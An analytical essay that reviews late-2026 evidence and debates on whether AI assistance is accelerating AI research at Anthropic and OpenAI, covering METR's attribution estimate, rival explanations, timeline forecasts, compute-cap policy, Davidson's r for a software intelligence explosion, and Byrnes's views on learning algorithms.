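The most detailed study of a recent acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

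The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives a lower figure, 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

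METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced the first rise in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

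The 80% is therefore closer to expert testimony than to a measurement that others can repeat. One point in its favour is that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Rival explanations

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, thinks reinforcement learning may be the cause of the faster progress. The best scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of that change, and Anthropic's models show no change at that time. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in the ordinary ECI.

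Each company thus sped up once, by about the same factor, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credited AI agents with the first acceleration, because the agents weren't yet good enough to help much. nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

Epoch AI has evidence for the first half of this account. Of the four measures it examined, the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing) and an index of mathematics benchmarks all rose faster than a single straight line from 2023 would predict. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted the measures best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves also fitted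 individual measures well.

It is harder to show that reinforcement learning caused the change in Anthropic's trend. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before the change. If reinforcement learning was the cause, the change must have come from its scale rather than its first use. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total compute growing any faster.

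OpenAI's recent record is harder to reconcile with this account. By Cotra and Denain's fit, OpenAI's pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning doesn't affect, has fallen seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. A larger training run could explain the faster decline, but the decline still shows that at least one kind of progress can speed up again at a company that already uses reinforcement learning heavily.

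Anthropic's scores may also have jumped because it trained a larger model. Its Mythos models, which first appeared in April 2026, are larger than the Opus models that used to be its best. With only a year of data, a single jump can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and also jumps by 8 points halfway through one year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year has a slope of 27 points a year, 1.8 times the true rate. In the following year, the slope returns to 15.

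Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support this reading but thinks that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. The timing is a problem, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and then to train the next one. If the slope steepened at the same moment as the jump, an earlier model must have started the steepening.

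The smaller Opus models have recently improved faster than Mythos, at about 35 points a year compared with 27 to 29. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may now be distilling Mythos into them, which would be a temporary catch-up effect. On this view, progress is about twice as fast now but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. dprkay also warns that the error bars are so wide that the whole pattern could be noise.

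Even if AI is speeding up research, it may deserve less than 80% of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI makes them more productive, the company has good reason to buy more compute for experiments as well. The essay uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 · (experiment compute)^0.45

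If labour and experiment compute both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

The higher share is the right one if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, since without AI it would have had neither the compute nor the productivity gain. The lower share is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how much limiting experiment compute would slow progress.

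OpenAI's published figures on its own research mostly measure activity. *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

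These figures show that AI does a growing share of OpenAI's research work, as METR's explanation would require at any company that AI is speeding up. They don't show how much faster the models improve as a result. OpenAI cautioned in its September report of the same name that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

### What each explanation predicts

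The explanations agree about the past year but differ about what should happen next.

| Main cause | Anthropic's scores from now on | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | The slope keeps rising as the models improve, unless ideas get harder to find just as fast | Companies whose researchers have better agents speed up more, including those that adopted reinforcement learning long ago |
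| Large-scale reinforcement learning arrived | A straight line at the new slope | Each company speeds up once, when it adopts the method, however good its agents are |
| A larger model | The slope falls back to its old value until the next increase in size | Smaller models speed up only if they learn from the larger one |
| More compute for experiments | Progress stays fast only while experiment compute grows quickly | A company with good agents but little spare compute speeds up less |

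A few more Anthropic models should be enough to test whether there was a single jump. The other explanations will be harder to separate, because companies tend to improve their agents, do more reinforcement learning and add compute at the same time. A straight line at the new slope wouldn't refute METR's explanation. Cotra argues that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to maintain the new pace.

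A company could get better evidence by limiting AI use in randomly chosen research teams. If those teams found improvements almost as quickly as the others, METR's 80% would be too high.

### From an attribution to a date

The AI Futures Project had been forecasting the automation of AI research with methods that didn't require explaining why a company's models were improving faster. Its original model extrapolated METR's time horizons. By August, the group preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers, then extrapolate that speedup to the point where AI could replace them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). It also tried extrapolating revenue.

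The November forecast depends on an outside attribution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine METR's doubling with its 80% share and conclude that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. That puts actual progress five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario the group published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. The group's forecasters now all think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

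The 1.7 figure depends on the overall speed-up and AI's share of it. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74. If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli argues, the figure is less than 1.41. If the overall speed-up is 1.4, as METR found with all developers' models, an 80% share gives 1.31. If nostalgebraist is right, the figure could be close to 1, and the past year would be little evidence of when AI will automate research. Lifland and colleagues say their conclusion holds if METR is right.

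The attribution of earlier progress enters the calculation too. Cotra asks how much AI must speed up researchers to double overall progress. With progress measured in effective compute, let g_c and g_a be the yearly growth in the logarithms of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If progress becomes s times as fast while training compute grows as before, algorithms must improve

s + (s − 1) · g_c / g_a

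times as fast as they used to. Cotra gets about 2.5 to 3 for a doubling. Research also needs compute for experiments, and if labour and compute are about equally important, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra squares a range of 2 to 3, which gives 4 to 9. Raising this because ideas get harder to find gives about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally.

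Suppose that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency used to improve 3-fold a year, doubling progress requires researchers to work about 11 times as fast, before any allowance for harder ideas. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the required speed-up is only 7. METR's uncertainty about s matters more. With s anywhere between 1.3 and 3, the required speed-up ranges from about 2 to more than 30. Good programming tools might double researchers' speed, but a 30-fold speed-up would mean that AI already does most of the thinking.

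### If compute stops growing

Chip shortages, lack of money or an international agreement could stop the growth of training compute. The simplest forecast for that case subtracts the part due to compute from the past rate of progress and assumes the part due to algorithms will continue. That forecast would be too high if many improvements are scale-dependent, as the retraining experiments suggest, because part of the measured algorithmic progress happened only because compute was growing and would stop when that growth stopped.

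Forethought's two doubling times for efficiency, 7 months along the compute frontier and 13 months at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, determine the size of the correction. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year and efficiency doubles every 7 months, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, a forecaster who kept the 7-month doubling time would expect effective compute to grow 3.3-fold a year, which is 45% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. With the 13-month doubling time, it would grow 1.9-fold a year, or 24% of the old pace.

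The difference matters for policy. One proposed agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and its authors assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. At that rate, after five years a run at the cap would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If the compute needed fell 1.9-fold a year instead, it would match a run of only about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Forethought therefore thinks that a cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that the case for also restricting research on algorithms is weaker.

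However, the 13-month figure is an unreliable guide to the future because it applies to training runs far below today's frontier and comes almost entirely from the one-off switch to Transformers.

It also describes pretraining loss, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward success, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured its compute-equivalent gain at several scales. Some other improvements shrink with scale. Filtering the training text helps small runs, but Forethought cites a study in which it eventually did harm.

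Scale dependence could even be a reason to expect faster progress than the historical record suggests. If each level of compute makes new improvements possible, there could be many more or many fewer available at 10^27 FLOP than at 10^18. Larger experiments also make these improvements easier to notice. At the sizes companies now train, for example, even a badly implemented Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. If compute stopped growing, companies could still find improvements that their current scale makes possible, and past rates of progress are weak evidence of how many remain.

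A forecaster also needs to know which kind of compute has stopped growing. A cap on the largest training runs would still let a company use more compute for experiments. A shortage of chips would limit both, which would slow research even on improvements that don't depend on scale.

### Davidson's r and the software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a scenario in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. Whether it can happen depends, in many models, on a number called r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way of estimating it:

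r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

r is how many times efficiency doubles each time research inputs double. Suppose AI does all the research. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If r is 2, doubling the research doubles efficiency twice, so the same chips can do four times as much research. Those two doublings of research then bring four more doublings of efficiency. If r is 0.5, one doubling of research brings half a doubling of efficiency, then a quarter.

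Scale-dependent gains can raise an estimate of r from below 1 to above it. If research inputs had doubled every year, a 7-month doubling time for efficiency would give an r of 1.7, but a 13-month doubling time would give 0.9. The lower figure applies to an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, because training compute would barely grow.

Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the bias is small in the figures that AI companies use. The size of the bias depends on how a company measures progress, which the essay illustrates with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. There are two ways to measure the gain from the new algorithms:

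- At the new scale, the company works out how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 3.3×.
- At the old scale, it trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 FLOP, then works out what the 2025 algorithms would need to match that. If the answer is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5×.

Measuring at the new scale is the natural choice, and Davidson guesses that companies do this, but the result includes some benefit from the larger training run. Measuring at the old scale excludes that benefit, so it better represents an explosion on fixed hardware. In this example, r falls by about a quarter, which would turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9.

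Davidson expects the real bias to be smaller because companies probably measure progress every few months. Each new algorithm then benefits from only a few months' growth in compute before it becomes part of the baseline. If the company in the example measured every quarter, the yearly overstatement would shrink to about a quarter of its size on a logarithmic scale, so a true gain of 2.5× would appear as about 2.7×. Davidson concludes that scale dependence is probably not a major obstacle to an explosion, and asks companies to publish how their new algorithms perform at the old scale.

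This reassurance applies to companies' internal figures, if the companies measure progress as Davidson guesses, but not to estimates from public records. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3× a year comes from models that span 11 years, during which compute grew about a million-fold, so an r that uses their figure could be much too high.

### Whether people or training design the learning algorithms

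Attribution is also relevant to an older dispute about where the next large advance will come from. In machine learning, people write an outer learning algorithm, such as gradient descent on a Transformer, which produces an inner algorithm, the trained model. Evolution produced the brain in a similar way, so some people expect training to discover a general intelligence without anyone understanding its design.

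Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) argues that people will probably design the essential learning algorithm themselves. Byrnes cites two track records. Engineers who wanted to copy something in nature, such as flight, studied how it worked and experimented with designs rather than simulating the evolution of flying bodies. People also invented every well-known learning algorithm, from convolutional networks to reinforcement learning methods.

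Byrnes also explains the second pattern, arguing that automated search works best for algorithms that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier fits this description because it runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every angle. A learning algorithm can take weeks to run, so a search can't try millions of versions, and it relies on fairly simple principles, so people can write it themselves.

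A commenter objected to both track records. The commenter argued that aircraft are a poor comparison because machine learning already relies on an enormous automated search, and its trained models have improved greatly while the outer algorithms changed little. The second record depends on what counts as a learning algorithm. GPT-3 can read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it, so by one ordinary definition training has already discovered a learning algorithm. If the term covers only algorithms that people understand, it is unsurprising that people designed all of them.

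Byrnes conceded that such track records provide only limited evidence. He replied that outer algorithms, such as Transformers and residual networks, had changed in important ways too. He doesn't think GPT-3's learning within one text is the right kind for a general intelligence, because the model can't keep building on what it has worked out.

They also disagreed about how much efficiency is lost when training is left to find everything. Byrnes expects a network that had to invent something like tree search to run it orders of magnitude less efficiently than a program written for the purpose. The commenter expects a loss of well under tenfold, provided the network design suits the hardware.

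Forecasters can't tell from the historical shares which track record is the right one. Ho and colleagues credit larger models and datasets with most of the improvement in language models' perplexity, which seems to support the view that progress comes from training. But people invented the designs being trained, and LSTMs would have gained much less from the same compute. AlphaGo Zero is ambiguous in the same way, because people wrote its tree search and self-play procedure, while training produced a network that could judge positions. The network played well even with search switched off, but it had learned to do so from games that used search.

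The choice has also become less clear since 2021. An AI agent uses the ordinary engineering approach when it reads papers, proposes a new optimiser and tests it, but the agent is itself a product of training. If METR is right about Anthropic, such agents already contribute a great deal to new algorithms. Byrnes could then be right that the next learning algorithm will come from deliberate design, but wrong that people will design it.

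Byrnes returned to part of this dispute in 2026, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He favours the view that once people know how to do something in machine learning, they quickly come close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The opposing view is that many improvements remain, together worth orders of magnitude, and that finding them takes thousands of person-years. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports his view, since he puts the gain from learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, at less than 10×.

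Byrnes takes this as a reason to expect a sudden change if someone discovers a kind of AI other than language models. Its developers would soon make it efficient, so others would not have a long period of gradual improvement in which to prepare. He expects such a system to need little training data or compute, which would make experiments even faster. He considers the evidence weak, says he has no experience training language models, and notes that other fields may have a different history.

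Image recognition may be one of them. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of a halving every nine months would compound to about 10,000× over a decade, although their figure includes everything that improved with time. The NanoGPT speedrun is also hard to reconcile with a nearby ceiling, since contestants achieved a 31-fold speed-up on a design people had studied for years. However, they got most of the speed-up by applying or adapting existing methods, and some of it may not carry over to larger models.

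The disagreement also matters for the explosion scenario. If known methods are already close to their limit, AI researchers working on language models would soon run out of large improvements, and r would fall below 1 until they found a new approach. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but the company redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.
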